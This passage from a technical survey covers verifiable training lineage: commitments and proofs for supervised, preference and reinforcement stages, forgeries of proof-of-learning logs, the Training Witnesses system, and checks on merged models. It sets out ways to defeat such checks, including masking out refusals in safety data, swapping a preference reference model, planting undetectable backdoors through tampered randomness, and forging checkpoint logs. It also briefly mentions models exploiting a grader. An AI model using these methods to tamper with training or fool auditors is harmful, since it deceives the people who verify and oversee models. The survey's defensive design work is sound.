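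*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, in which the tampered random numbers set the initial weights. A stage that starts from a committed checkpoint leaves less room for this attack, though new adapters or output layers still need random initial values.

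A record can handle the order in three ways:

1. *A public seed.* The verifier recomputes which examples belong in each batch. This is the easiest method to check, and the public randomness recommended earlier for seeds also stops the developer from choosing the order.
2. *A committed permutation.* The developer publishes a commitment to the full ordered list before training. This prevents later changes but doesn't show that the developer chose the list innocently.
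3. *Hidden but proved sampling.* The developer keeps the selection secret and proves that each example belongs to the committed dataset.

Akgül and colleagues support both public and hidden sampling. In their hidden mode, the proofs can also enforce quotas, such as a ceiling on medical examples per pass through the data. But the trainer chooses the secret seed, and a selection can pass the membership and quota checks without being random. It would be better for the developer to commit to a secret number, wait for a public random value, and derive the seed from both inside the proof. Outsiders then can't compute the order, and the developer can't predict it when making the commitment. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar remedies, including having a group of servers jointly generate the randomness, which works if at least one server is honest.

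Some developers have good reasons to plan the order of training data. *SLAI T-Rex* (AI Training Platform Team, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) describes fine-tuning a model for operations research on a schedule that raised the share of operations research problems from 10% to 40%. The model also had to solve more than 85% of a test set before training moved on to a harder format. The order of such a run can't be written down in advance because it depends on the test results, so the record has to commit to the rule and the test set instead, and the proof has to cover the test.

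### Supervised and preference training

A *side input* is a model or dataset, other than the starting weights, that shapes a stage. Supervised fine-tuning needs the least: example conversations, the tokenizer and the mask. Liang and colleagues write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_{i+1}\log p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i}),$$

where $m_{i+1}$ is 1 if the model should learn to predict token $x_{i+1}$ and 0 if not. The mask looks like a technicality, but a developer who could set it freely could put zeros on every refusal in the safety examples. The dataset commitment would still cover those examples, and the model would learn nothing from the refusals. The developer should either commit to the mask along with the data or let $C$ compute it by a fixed rule.

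Preference training usually involves a second model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the widely used method of that name, in which each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w)-h(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

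Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen *reference model*, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative likelihood under the reference model.

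Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised model as the reference whenever it is available. In the example, S is both the starting point and the reference, so $h$ is zero for both responses at the start and every pair has the same weight, 0.5. Suppose the developer secretly substitutes a reference that gives the preferred response in one pair a lower probability, by 22% per token over 200 tokens. The log-probability of the whole response is then lower by about 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair barely affects training. A developer who could choose the reference freely could therefore remove almost all the effect of selected preferences, even though the committed dataset still contained them.

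The proof of the preference stage needs two input commitments, one to the starting weights and one to the reference model, and the verifier must check that both equal the final commitment of the supervised proof. Akgül and colleagues mention preference training only as a possible extension and don't say how the proof would fix the reference model. With low-rank fine-tuning this would be easy, because the frozen original weights can serve as the reference and the proof already commits to them. For full fine-tuning, the developer could prove the reference model's probabilities once per preference pair and reuse them, since the model never changes.

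If the supervised model isn't available, for instance because another company kept it, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference on the preferred responses. This training is a separate stage and needs its own proof.

### Reinforcement learning and the record as a graph

Reinforcement learning has the most side inputs. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several attempts at each prompt and compares them with each other. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) gives the objective, which training maximizes, as

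$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\!\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The *advantage* $\hat A_i$ is attempt $i$'s reward $R_i$ measured relative to the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model.

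The rewards come from a *grader*, which may be a program that checks answers or a *reward model* trained to imitate human judgements. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the grader wrongly fails the last attempt, they become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so one grading error changes every attempt's advantage. The record therefore has to specify the grader's exact code or weights. When the attempts use tools or run programs, it also has to specify the *environment*, the software that responds to them. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) notes that the older method PPO trains another network to predict rewards. That network adds its own weights and moments to the training state.

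More than one model may be a plausible reference. In the usual pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the supervised model is both the starting point and the reference. The example adds a preference stage after the supervised one, so its developer could choose S or P. The choice matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites earlier work in which a weak penalty let models exploit the grader instead of improving.

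The developer can't commit to the training text in advance, because the model writes it as its weights change. The selection of prompts can also depend on the weights. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a GRPO variant that drops every prompt on which all attempts succeed or all fail, since those prompts provide no learning signal. The developer can commit to the prompts and the selection rule before training, and to the attempts and rewards as the run produces them.

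None of the training proofs described so far covers reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues point out that PPO, direct preference optimization and GRPO only replace the loss in the update, but a full proof would also have to cover where the text comes from. It would have to show that the right weights generated each attempt with the declared random numbers, and that the grader and the environment, often ordinary programs not designed for proving, ran correctly. Even without those checks, at VeriLoRA's 122 seconds per example for a 3-billion-weight model, one update on 64 prompts with eight attempts each would take about 17 hours to prove on one GPU, and 1,000 updates would take about two years. A more modest proof could take the committed attempts and rewards as given and cover only the updates. It would establish that training on those texts turned P into R, but not that the model generated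 the texts or that the rewards were correct.

A reward model also has ancestors. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers often make one by taking the supervised model, adding a new layer that outputs a single score, and training it on human preferences. If the example's developer builds a reward model V from S in this way, the record stops being a chain and becomes a graph:

$$B \to S \to P \to R, \qquad S \to V, \qquad S \dashrightarrow P, \quad P \dashrightarrow R, \quad V \dashrightarrow R.$$

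Solid arrows show which checkpoint supplied a stage's starting weights, and dashed arrows show which models were side inputs to a stage. A customer can confirm that R descends from B by following only the solid arrows from B to R, but has to follow every arrow, including those into V, to find out whether a banned dataset influenced R. If each entry contains the hashes of its inputs' entries, the graph can't contain a cycle, because an entry in the cycle would have to contain a hash that depends on that same entry.

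Engineers already keep simpler graphs of this kind for their own use. The Shenzhen team's software writes a description of each stage as it finishes, and links fine-tuning to earlier training by checking that the fine-tuning program loaded its checkpoint from the path where the training program saved it. It labels every link with a confidence level, from an exact match between descriptions down to "missing". The resulting graph helps engineers find out why a score dropped, but it's weak evidence for an outsider, since anyone can overwrite a file without changing its path. Replacing the paths with weight commitments would fix this with little overhead.

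The example has three training stages, with a reset before each, and uses P as the reference for reinforcement learning. The full list of its commitments follows.

| | Supervised, B → S | Preference, S → P | Reinforcement, P → R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | B | S | P |
| Optimizer at the start | zero, by declaration | zero, by declaration | zero, by declaration |
| Data fixed beforehand | conversations and mask | prompts with preferred and rejected responses | prompts and the rule for selecting them |
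| Data created during the stage | none | none | attempts, rewards, and which weights wrote each attempt |
| Other models | none | reference S | reference P, reward model V |
| Programs and settings | tokenizer, procedure, schedule, precision | the same, and $\beta$ | the same, and the group size, sampling settings and environment |
| Randomness | data order, dropout | data order, dropout | data order, dropout, sampling of attempts |
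| Final weights | S | P | R |

If the developer proves a stage in segments, each boundary between segments needs the training state as well as the weights. The reward model V needs its own entry, with S as its starting weights, the seed for its new layer, and its preference data. If V belongs to another company, that company can supply the entry and a proof without revealing the data. If it refuses, the developer can still commit to V's weights, and customers will know which reward model was used to train R but not how V was made.

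## Logs of checkpoints as evidence of training, and how they were forged

Proving a stage can take months of computing, and none of the training proofs described so far covers reinforcement learning. A *checkpoint log* is a form of evidence that takes less computing. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the batches used between them. An auditor re-runs parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one saved checkpoint to the next. Researchers proposed such logs in 2021, and others forged them the same year. Some of the weaknesses that allowed the forgeries would do just as much harm in a chain of cryptographic proofs.

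### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a training log that the owner of a stolen model could use to show that they trained it, and that a company could use to check the work of others it pays to train. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ updates and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.

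To check a segment, the verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the $k$ updates on the recorded batches and compares its result $W'_{t+k}$ with the next saved checkpoint. It accepts the segment if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Some tolerance is unavoidable on ordinary hardware, because GPUs and their software libraries introduce small random differences. Jia and colleagues measured how fast these grow, using the distance between two independently trained models as a yardstick. For a small image classifier, repeating a single update gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 updates, with the same start and the same batches, gave an error of 95.5%. A complete re-run thus resembles the original hardly more than an unrelated model does, so the verifier has to compare short segments.

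Shorter segments require storing more checkpoints. Jia and colleagues point out that developers often save a checkpoint after every pass through the data anyway, and that the errors are still tolerable at that spacing. But each pass is then a single segment, so checking one segment per pass means repeating all the training. The spacing is an even bigger problem for large models. The K2 Team kept checkpoints of its largest model about 5,000 updates apart, so re-running one segment would mean training on about 168 billion tokens.

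To limit the work, Jia and colleagues had the verifier check only the few largest updates in each pass. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who skips some of the training has to make a large update somewhere.

They also anticipated lineage records. If a run starts from trained weights, its log must come with an earlier log for those weights, and so on back to a random start. They call this a *chain of trust*. Without it, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more updates and present the stolen weights as a lucky starting point. An honest chain's chance of passing is the product of its logs' chances, so four logs that each pass 99% of the time would all pass about 96% of the time. When a run starts from random weights, a statistical test checks that they look like draws from the declared distribution.

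A checkpoint log is much weaker evidence than a stage proof. To check a log, the verifier needs the weights, the batches and enough GPUs to repeat part of the run, and anyone without these has to trust the verifier. A stage proof also makes it infeasible to prove a false statement, whereas Jia and colleagues argued only that forging a log takes at least as much computation as honest training. That would be enough in a dispute over theft, because a thief who has to do that much computation gains nothing by stealing the model. But a developer who wants to hide a model's origin might be willing to do it.

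### The forgeries

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if each recorded checkpoint lies within a tolerance of what the training rule would produce, so a valid log can differ from what happened. With a tolerance of 0.05, a verifier would accept S as the result of an update that really leaves B unchanged, because the distance from B to S is about 0.045. Small errors can also add up to a large one. The unrelated model U is 4.08 away from S, and a log with 82 segments could cover that distance without exceeding the tolerance in any segment.

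The forgers each attacked a different assumption behind the logs:

| Assumption | Result | Cost compared with honest training | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A batch that reproduces a checkpoint is the batch that produced it | Zhang and colleagues defeated it | about 17%, 38% and 3% on three image datasets | ResNet-20, ResNet-50, ResNet-18 |
| One fixed tolerance separates hardware noise from cheating | Fang and colleagues defeated it | no training; per segment, about a third of the work of one update | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 |
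| The largest updates represent all the others | Fang and colleagues defeated it | about 1.3% of the updates, if the log stores every update | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 |
| Knowing the final weights doesn't make a valid log cheaper to produce | Fang and colleagues could not defeat it | none of their attempts was cheaper than training | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, made up the intermediate checkpoints and imperceptibly altered the training images until the verifier's re-run fell within the tolerance. The percentages in the table compare the length of the shortest forgery that passed with the length at which forging took as long as training. They assume that forging time is proportional to length. The forgery also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of a dataset, so a verifier could not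 expose it by looking for altered copies of the honest trainer's images. The forged starting weights were not really random. The statistical test checks only the overall distribution of the weights, so a forger can still choose which weight gets which value.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, agreed that the logs were insecure but thought that this attack missed the main reasons. The attack worked with segments of 100 updates and a generous tolerance, but failed when they made both ten times smaller for one of the datasets. The verifier, not the trainer, should set these values, so it could easily have blocked the attack.

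Their own forgery, which exploits the fixed tolerance, is harder to block. It works even if the verifier checks every segment, because a forger can always make the steps smaller than the tolerance. A verifier who lowered the tolerance enough to prevent this would start rejecting honest logs. They found a partial remedy, which is to scale the tolerance to the size of each update. This stopped every forgery known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones.

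The rule of checking the five largest updates in each pass failed because a forger who knows the rule can perform five large updates honestly and invent the rest. In the experiments, the verifier picked the five honest updates every time.

The last assumption held up. Fang and colleagues tried to construct a genuinely valid log that ended at someone else's weights by reordering the training data, synthesizing new data and manipulating the optimizer. None of these methods succeeded with less work than training. Anyone is also unlikely to reach the same weights by accident, since independent runs of the smaller model ended about 71 units apart, although the weights were only about 55 units from zero.

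All seven inventors of proof-of-learning co-wrote this second critique, which concludes that nobody can currently design a checkpoint log with provable security, because the proof would require a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. Researchers would need an accurate model of how hardware noise affects training, and would need to know whether having a trained model makes it easier to find a valid training path that ends at that model. Fang and colleagues suggest relying more on cryptographic commitments in the meantime.

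### Repairs

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, shifted the question from who trained a model to which data they used. They define a *proof of training data* as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to choose the randomness afterwards. The protocol also relies on models temporarily overfitting to examples they have just seen, so if a batch is logged shortly before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should do unusually well on that batch. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every forgery then known from work on proof-of-learning.

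Overfitting is better evidence that the trainer used the declared data than that it used no other data. Liu and Sharma later tested the method and found that it could not reliably detect extra, undeclared data. A model trained on extra data still overfits to the declared batches, so it passes the test.

In *data forging*, a related problem, the trainer keeps the real checkpoints but swaps the recorded batches for others that give nearly the same update. Suppose each example pulls a single weight towards a target number. A batch with the targets 1 and −1 gives exactly the same update as a batch with the targets 3 and −3, because the update depends only on the average target. A developer accused of training on someone's data might use such a swap to produce a log that omits it. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated the known attacks on neural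 networks and found that the substitute batches reproduce the original update much less accurately than an honest re-run does, so a verifier with a tight tolerance can detect the swap. This result covers only the known attacks, and the one-weight example shows that exact substitutes can exist.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier designs for relying on intuition to tell honest logs from forged ones. It formally models a wide range of attacks and derives a test from that model. A scheme based on this test resisted the forgeries that had broken earlier schemes. But the analysis covers only attacks within the formal model, and the scheme is meant for ownership disputes, where the forger is an outsider with a stolen copy of the network. In a lineage record, the possible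 forger is the developer, who has every checkpoint and batch from the real run.

### What random checks can catch

Checking updates at random, instead of by a rule known in advance, prevents a forger from preparing only the updates that the verifier will check. Its weakness is arithmetic. Suppose a stage has 10,000 transitions from one set of weights to the next, exactly one of them is false, and the verifier checks each with a probability of 1%. The false transition escapes 99% of the time. With $n$ false transitions, the chance that all of them escape is

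$$0.99^n,$$

which is 90% for ten, 37% for a hundred and 1% for 459. To catch a single false transition with 99% certainty, the verifier has to check 99% of the run.

Random checks of the transitions between checkpoints will almost certainly catch a provider that skips most of the training to save money, because it has to fake thousands of them. The checks are much less likely to catch a developer who wants to hide where a model came from. That developer needs only one false transition, in which it replaces the weights with those of another model, and can train honestly before and after it.

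Penalties can make up for rare checks when the cheater is after money. If a developer gains one dollar by cheating and gets caught 1% of the time, a fine of more than 99 dollars makes cheating unprofitable on average. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao et al., 2024) takes this approach, using rewards and penalties to make honest training the most profitable choice rather than trying to make forgery impossible. The approach is less convincing for provenance, because a company that could lose a licence or a lawsuit may have more at stake than any deposit it is willing to put down.

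### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system (September 2026) is a much faster version of the log. It makes a small record of every update instead of storing complete checkpoints at intervals. A recording program runs beside the training program on the trainer's machine.

1. Before each update, it records a short *sketch* of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
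2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
3. It then derives a random number from everything recorded so far and a secret. With a probability of 1%, this number triggers a replay, in which the program repeats the update and compares the results.
4. It signs the entry and links it by a hash to the previous one.

The sketch is the main innovation. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results, which is fast enough to do at every update. For a model with two weights and the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the sketch of B is $0.6 \times 0.50 - 0.8 \times 1.25 = -0.70$, while that of S is −0.68. A change from B to (0.58, −1.31) would go undetected because those weights also give −0.70, but any undetected change has to alter both weights. In general, with $l$ directions, an undetected change must alter at least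 $l+1$ weights in the same row of a matrix.

For a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%, far less than a cryptographic proof would. With 1% of the updates replayed, it almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough to poison a model effectively. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model with 100 million weights while preserving its sketch, but they could not change its behaviour on chosen text much without also damaging its behaviour on ordinary training text.

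The replays run on the trainer's own hardware, and the verifier sees only the signed results. Liu and Sharma's subtitle is "Trusting the Training without Trusting the Trainer", but the verifier still has to trust the recording program. Liu and Sharma hide the program's signing keys by scrambling its code, and assume that the trainer can't extract them or change how the program behaves. A trainer who did either could sign an invented history. There is little evidence that this is hard. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, which failed to forge a record in eight hours, and they describe this test as a minimal exercise, not a full security audit. The design also allows for a recording program that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution, but the fast version doesn't do this. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies the software, could fill the same role.

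Two more assumptions matter for lineage. The first is that each run counts as one attempt and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Otherwise a cheater could keep restarting until the random checks missed the cheating, so someone outside the company has to keep a list of attempts. The second is that the verifier has the starting weights and optimizer state. Liu and Sharma make no claim about where these came from or what is hidden in them. The second assumption suits a stage that starts from a public base checkpoint, but not the example's preference stage if S is secret.

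The security theorem bounds the chance that a record with at least $n$ bad updates passes. Leaving out negligible terms, the bound is

$$\left(1 - p\,\frac{g}{N}\right)^n,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a replay, $N$ the number of weights, and $g$ the smallest number of weights that a change must alter to stay out of the sketch. The fraction $g/N$ appears because the theorem counts on only one randomly chosen weight, besides the sketch, to expose a false set of weights during a replay. For illustration, let $g$ be 100. With 2.02 billion weights and $p = 0.01$, the bound for one bad update is 0.9999999995, which is no guarantee at all. It would take over nine billion bad updates to bring the bound down to 1%.

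This is the worst case, in which the change is designed to evade the sketch. A replay always catches a change that shows in the sketch, but 99% of updates are not replayed, so a single bad update still escapes 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma argue that a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to get past the checks. That figure is right for a cheater who makes about 460 bad updates, but one who makes a single bad update will usually succeed on the first attempt.

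Comparing every weight during a replay should make the worst case as good as the ordinary one, and it shouldn't slow training much because replays are rare. The developer could also rule out a swap for an unrelated model by adding one of Shang and Chen's difference proofs for the stage's first and last checkpoints. Together, these checks would still miss a small manual edit, such as a backdoor planted in a single update, but they would be reasonable evidence for a stage too long to prove, provided the record doesn't present them as a proof.

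### What carries over to chains of proofs

A stage proof that covers every update exactly removes the failures caused by sampling and tolerance. A single false transition among 10,000 makes the whole statement false, and a forger cannot pass the check by taking small steps, because each update has only one correct output. Allowing a tolerance, as Akgül and colleagues' design does, leaves room for the same kind of drift as in Fang and colleagues' forged logs.

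The links between proofs must be just as strict. The preference stage must start from exactly S, even if two companies' software rounds differently, because a tolerance for small differences could hide an edit, and each further link would leave room for another. This is another reason to declare any rounding as a stage of its own. If the developer proves a stage in segments, the segments must also be consecutive. Valid proofs of updates 1 to 4,000 and 4,002 to 10,000 leave update 4,001 unproven, and the developer could swap the model at that update.

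Exact proofs of training updates don't show where the starting model came from. A developer could take a rival's model, call it B and prove every later update correctly. The chain would be valid, just as the thief's log would be valid if the verifier accepted the stolen weights as a lucky random initialization. The record therefore has to fix B independently, either as a public checkpoint with a dated commitment or through an earlier proof. If the run supposedly starts from scratch, a statistical test for randomness isn't enough, and the starting weights should come from a seed that the developer couldn't choose.

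Letting the developer choose the dataset after training is just as dangerous. In the one-weight example, a proof with the targets 3 and −3 would be valid even if the developer had trained on 1 and −1. Committing to the data and their order before training prevents this substitution, because the developer would have to find the substitute data before knowing which weights the run will produce.

The rule of checking the largest updates failed because forgers knew in advance which updates the verifier would check. A stage proof has no updates to sample, but the verifier tests it at random points, and a developer who knew those points in advance could forge the proof. The developer therefore has to commit to the weights, the data and the intermediate results before anyone draws the points.

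## Merged models: checkpoints with several parents

*Merging* combines the weights of several trained models into one model without further training. Developers use it to give one model the skills of several specialists, as the K2 Team did with its five. In the example, M is the average of R and its sibling R′.

A merge breaks a linear chain of proofs. It involves no training updates, so neither a training proof nor a checkpoint log can cover it. It also has at least two parents, while the rule for joining stages compares one ending commitment with one starting commitment. For the simplest merging methods, a customer can easily check the merge by adding the parents' commitments together.

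### How developers merge models

The parents need the same architecture and, in practice, a common base. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from one base still use each internal unit for roughly the same purpose, while models trained separately don't. The simplest method is a weighted average of the parents' weights $W_i$:

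$$W_M = \sum_i \alpha_i W_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

*Task arithmetic*, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, adds up the changes that each parent made to the base:

$$W_M = W_B + \lambda \sum_i (W_i - W_B).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the changes count, and the developer usually finds a good value by testing.

Changes from different parents can cancel out. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-step method to reduce this. Suppose one parent changed four of the base's weights by (9, −1, 4, 2) units and the other changed them by (−5, 1, 2, 7).

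1. *Trim.* Keep each parent's largest changes, here the top half, and set the rest to zero. This leaves (9, 0, 4, 0) and (−5, 0, 0, 7).
2. *Elect a sign.* Add the trimmed changes, which gives (4, 0, 4, 7), and note the sign of each total.
3. *Merge.* For each weight, average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign. The result is (9, 0, 4, 7), where a plain average would give (2, 0, 3, 4.5).

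The developer then multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the base. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents DARE, which instead sets changes to zero at random, each with probability $p$. It multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected change the same. At $p = 0.9$, a remaining change of 0.002 becomes 0.02.

### Checking a merge by adding commitments

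Let R be (8, −20) and R′ be (12, −16) at scale 16. (R has the same numbers as B here only to keep the arithmetic easy.) Their average M is (10, −18). A Pedersen commitment to two weights has the form $w_1G_1 + w_2G_2 + rH$, where $r$ is the salt and $G_1$, $G_2$ and $H$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. The developer publishes three commitments:

$$c_R = 8G_1 - 20G_2 + rH, \qquad c_{R'} = 12G_1 - 16G_2 + r'H, \qquad c_M = 10G_1 - 18G_2 + sH.$$

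The verifier sees only the commitments $c_R$, $c_{R'}$ and $c_M$, which are three points on the curve. It adds the first two and subtracts the third twice. The weights cancel, leaving $(r + r' - 2s)H$. The developer reveals the number $r + r' - 2s$, and the verifier checks that multiplying $H$ by it gives the same point. Because $s$ is random, the number reveals nothing about the weights. If M had any other weights, some multiple of $G_1$ or $G_2$ would remain, and a developer who could still pass the check could open one commitment in two ways. The verifier's work is the same for 13 billion weights as for two, because a commitment to a whole model is a single point.

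No one appears to have built a proof system for merged language models, so this construction follows from known properties of commitments and is untested at that scale. The closest precedents come from *federated learning*, in which many parties train copies of one model and a server averages them. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes the simplest form of the addition check, which uses no salt and suits only public weights. In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), auditors check the sum of salted commitments in under ten seconds.

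The check needs commitments that can be added together to give a commitment to the sum of the weights, and hashes lack this property. A developer who identified checkpoints by hashes, as Akgül and colleagues do, would have to recompute the hash of every parent and of the child inside a proof. Publishing a homomorphic commitment next to each file hash avoids this. If all the weights are public, the customer needs no cryptographic proof and can repeat the merge, which doesn't require a GPU, and hash the result.

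Rounding complicates the check. If R′ is (13, −16), the average is (10.5, −18), and 10.5 isn't a whole number. A check that only compares commitments could accept a wrong value, because field arithmetic wraps around. In a field of 101 elements, twice 61 is 122, which wraps to 21, so 61 would pass as half of 21. The developer therefore has to prove that each of M's weights lies in the normal range and is the correctly rounded average.

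Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, give a test for the rounding. If $m$ parents' values add up to $S$, a whole number $z$ lies within half a unit of the average when

$$-m \le 2(mz - S) \le m.$$

For $S = 21$ and $m = 2$, both 10 and 11 pass. That is acceptable in a federated average, but about half of all sums of two whole numbers are odd, so a developer merging two models with 13 billion weights each could choose between two values for about 6.5 billion of the merged weights. A lineage record should use $<$ in place of the first $\le$, so that only 11 passes.

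Lesaignoux and colleagues publish a separate commitment for every weight. They could generate and verify proofs for their small models within minutes, but at about 29 bytes each, commitments to 13 billion weights would take up about 380 gigabytes per parent. A language model would need one commitment for many weights, and a proof linking it to the rounding test. The prover would have to commit to a remainder for each weight, which is about as much work as committing to another model of the same size. Liao and colleagues committed to 13 billion weights in 554 seconds, so a merge proof should take minutes or hours rather than months.

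The developer can also postpone the rounding until the stage that produces Q. The sum (21, −36) is the exact average at scale 32, so the record can hold M at that scale.

### Methods that need more than addition

Task arithmetic passes the same check as a weighted average because, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, it is a weighted average with the base as another parent. With two fine-tuned parents and $\lambda = 0.4$, the base has a coefficient of 0.2.

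Other methods calculate their coefficients from the weights or from data. *SLERP* follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line, so its coefficients depend on the angle between the parents. For close siblings the result is almost the same as a weighted average, but the small difference would fail an exact check. *Fisher weighting* gives each weight its own coefficient, based on how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

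| Method | What the developer must prove, besides the sum and its rounding |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | nothing |
| Task arithmetic | nothing, if the base's commitment is included |
| SLERP | the angle between the parents and the coefficients that follow from it |
| Fisher weighting | gradients on committed data, and a division for each weight |
| TIES | which changes are largest, and the sign of each total |
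| DARE | that the dropped changes follow from a committed random seed |

Many developers also vary the coefficients from layer to layer. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a merge that Bin Adil and Aamir analyse, uses opposite schedules for the attention layers and the other layers. A single commitment to the whole model allows only one coefficient per parent, so such a merge needs a separate commitment for each weight matrix.

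Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that proving sorts and comparisons of secret values takes a lot of computation. For TIES, the developer can avoid sorting by committing to a cut-off and proving that the right number of weight changes reach it, with a fixed rule for ties. The proof still needs a comparison for every weight of every parent. DARE's seed, like a training seed, should come from public randomness after the developer has committed to the parents.

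A developer who wants a check that takes little compute may not lose much quality. In Yadav and colleagues' tests without tuning data, merged T5-large language models averaged 73.5 with task arithmetic, 74.4 with TIES and 59.6 with plain weight averaging. But on a small image model, TIES scored 12 points higher than task arithmetic.

Folding a low-rank adapter into its base adds the product of the adapter's two thin matrices to the base weights. Adding the commitments to those matrices doesn't give a commitment to their product, so the developer has to commit to the product and prove it correct, for example with sumcheck, before a verifier can check the addition. Averaging several adapters is ambiguous, because averaging the products and averaging the factors generally give different models. If each thin matrix is a single number, adapters of 2 × 3 and 4 × 1 add 6 and 4 to the base, for an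 average of 5, while averaging the factors first gives 3 × 2 = 6. The record also has to identify the base that the adapter was trained on. Otherwise, someone could fold an adapter trained on B into a different base S and have valid proofs of both the training and the folding, although nobody trained the combination.

### Undeclared parents and chosen coefficients

If the developer mixes 10% of a rival's model into M but declares only R and R′ as parents, the commitments don't add up and the check fails. The developer could instead mix the rival's model into R′ beforehand and declare the result as a parent, but would then have no valid proof leading from B to that parent.

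Unrestricted coefficients would defeat the check. If each weight can have its own pair of coefficients, (−9, 10) for the first weight and (−12, 13) for the second turn R = (8, −20) and R′ = (12, −16) into (48, 32), which is the unrelated model U at scale 16. Both pairs add up to one, as the formula requires. The declared procedure must therefore limit the developer to a few coefficients, such as one per parent for each matrix, or the proof must cover how each coefficient was calculated.

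Developers often search for the coefficients, even when there are only a few. Ilharco and colleagues tried adding the changes from each of 427 public checkpoints to their own model, and used held-out data to choose the best checkpoint and coefficient. Liang and colleagues' proofs take 131 seconds per test sequence for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the scores of 427 candidates on 100 sequences each would take about 65 days.

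For most purposes the record can treat the chosen coefficients as declared constants, since the search doesn't affect M's descent. It should still list the evaluation data as a side input, because M's score on those data is no longer an independent test. The data have only a small influence on M, because choosing among 427 checkpoints and, say, 20 coefficients passes at most about 13 bits of information from the data to the model.

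### Parents without records and parents with secret weights

Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, have no documented parentage. If M is a merge of 90% R and 10% X, where X is one of these models, the record can trace R to B but must mark X's history as unknown. X's small coefficient gives little protection, because X's maker could exaggerate a harmful change tenfold and let the merge shrink it to the intended size. A proof that X lies close to B would limit how far the change could be exaggerated. Verifiers can search for missing ancestors with statistical tests on the weights, but in one of Bin Adil and Aamir's cases, leaving out the true parent made a grandparent appear to contribute 44%.

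If two companies own R and R′ and want to hide them from each other, they need a third party to merge them. Lesaignoux and colleagues use a server for this. It sees all the weights, while the public sees only commitments and proofs. Each participant signs its commitments for a particular round and posts them to a public list that nobody can edit, so the server can't drop or replace a parent unnoticed.

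With only two parents, however, either company can compute the other's parent as soon as it receives M. The owner of R doubles M, (10, −18), subtracts R, (8, −20), and obtains R′, (12, −16). With three or more parents, an owner who doesn't collude with others learns only the weighted total of the other parents.

### What a merged model inherits

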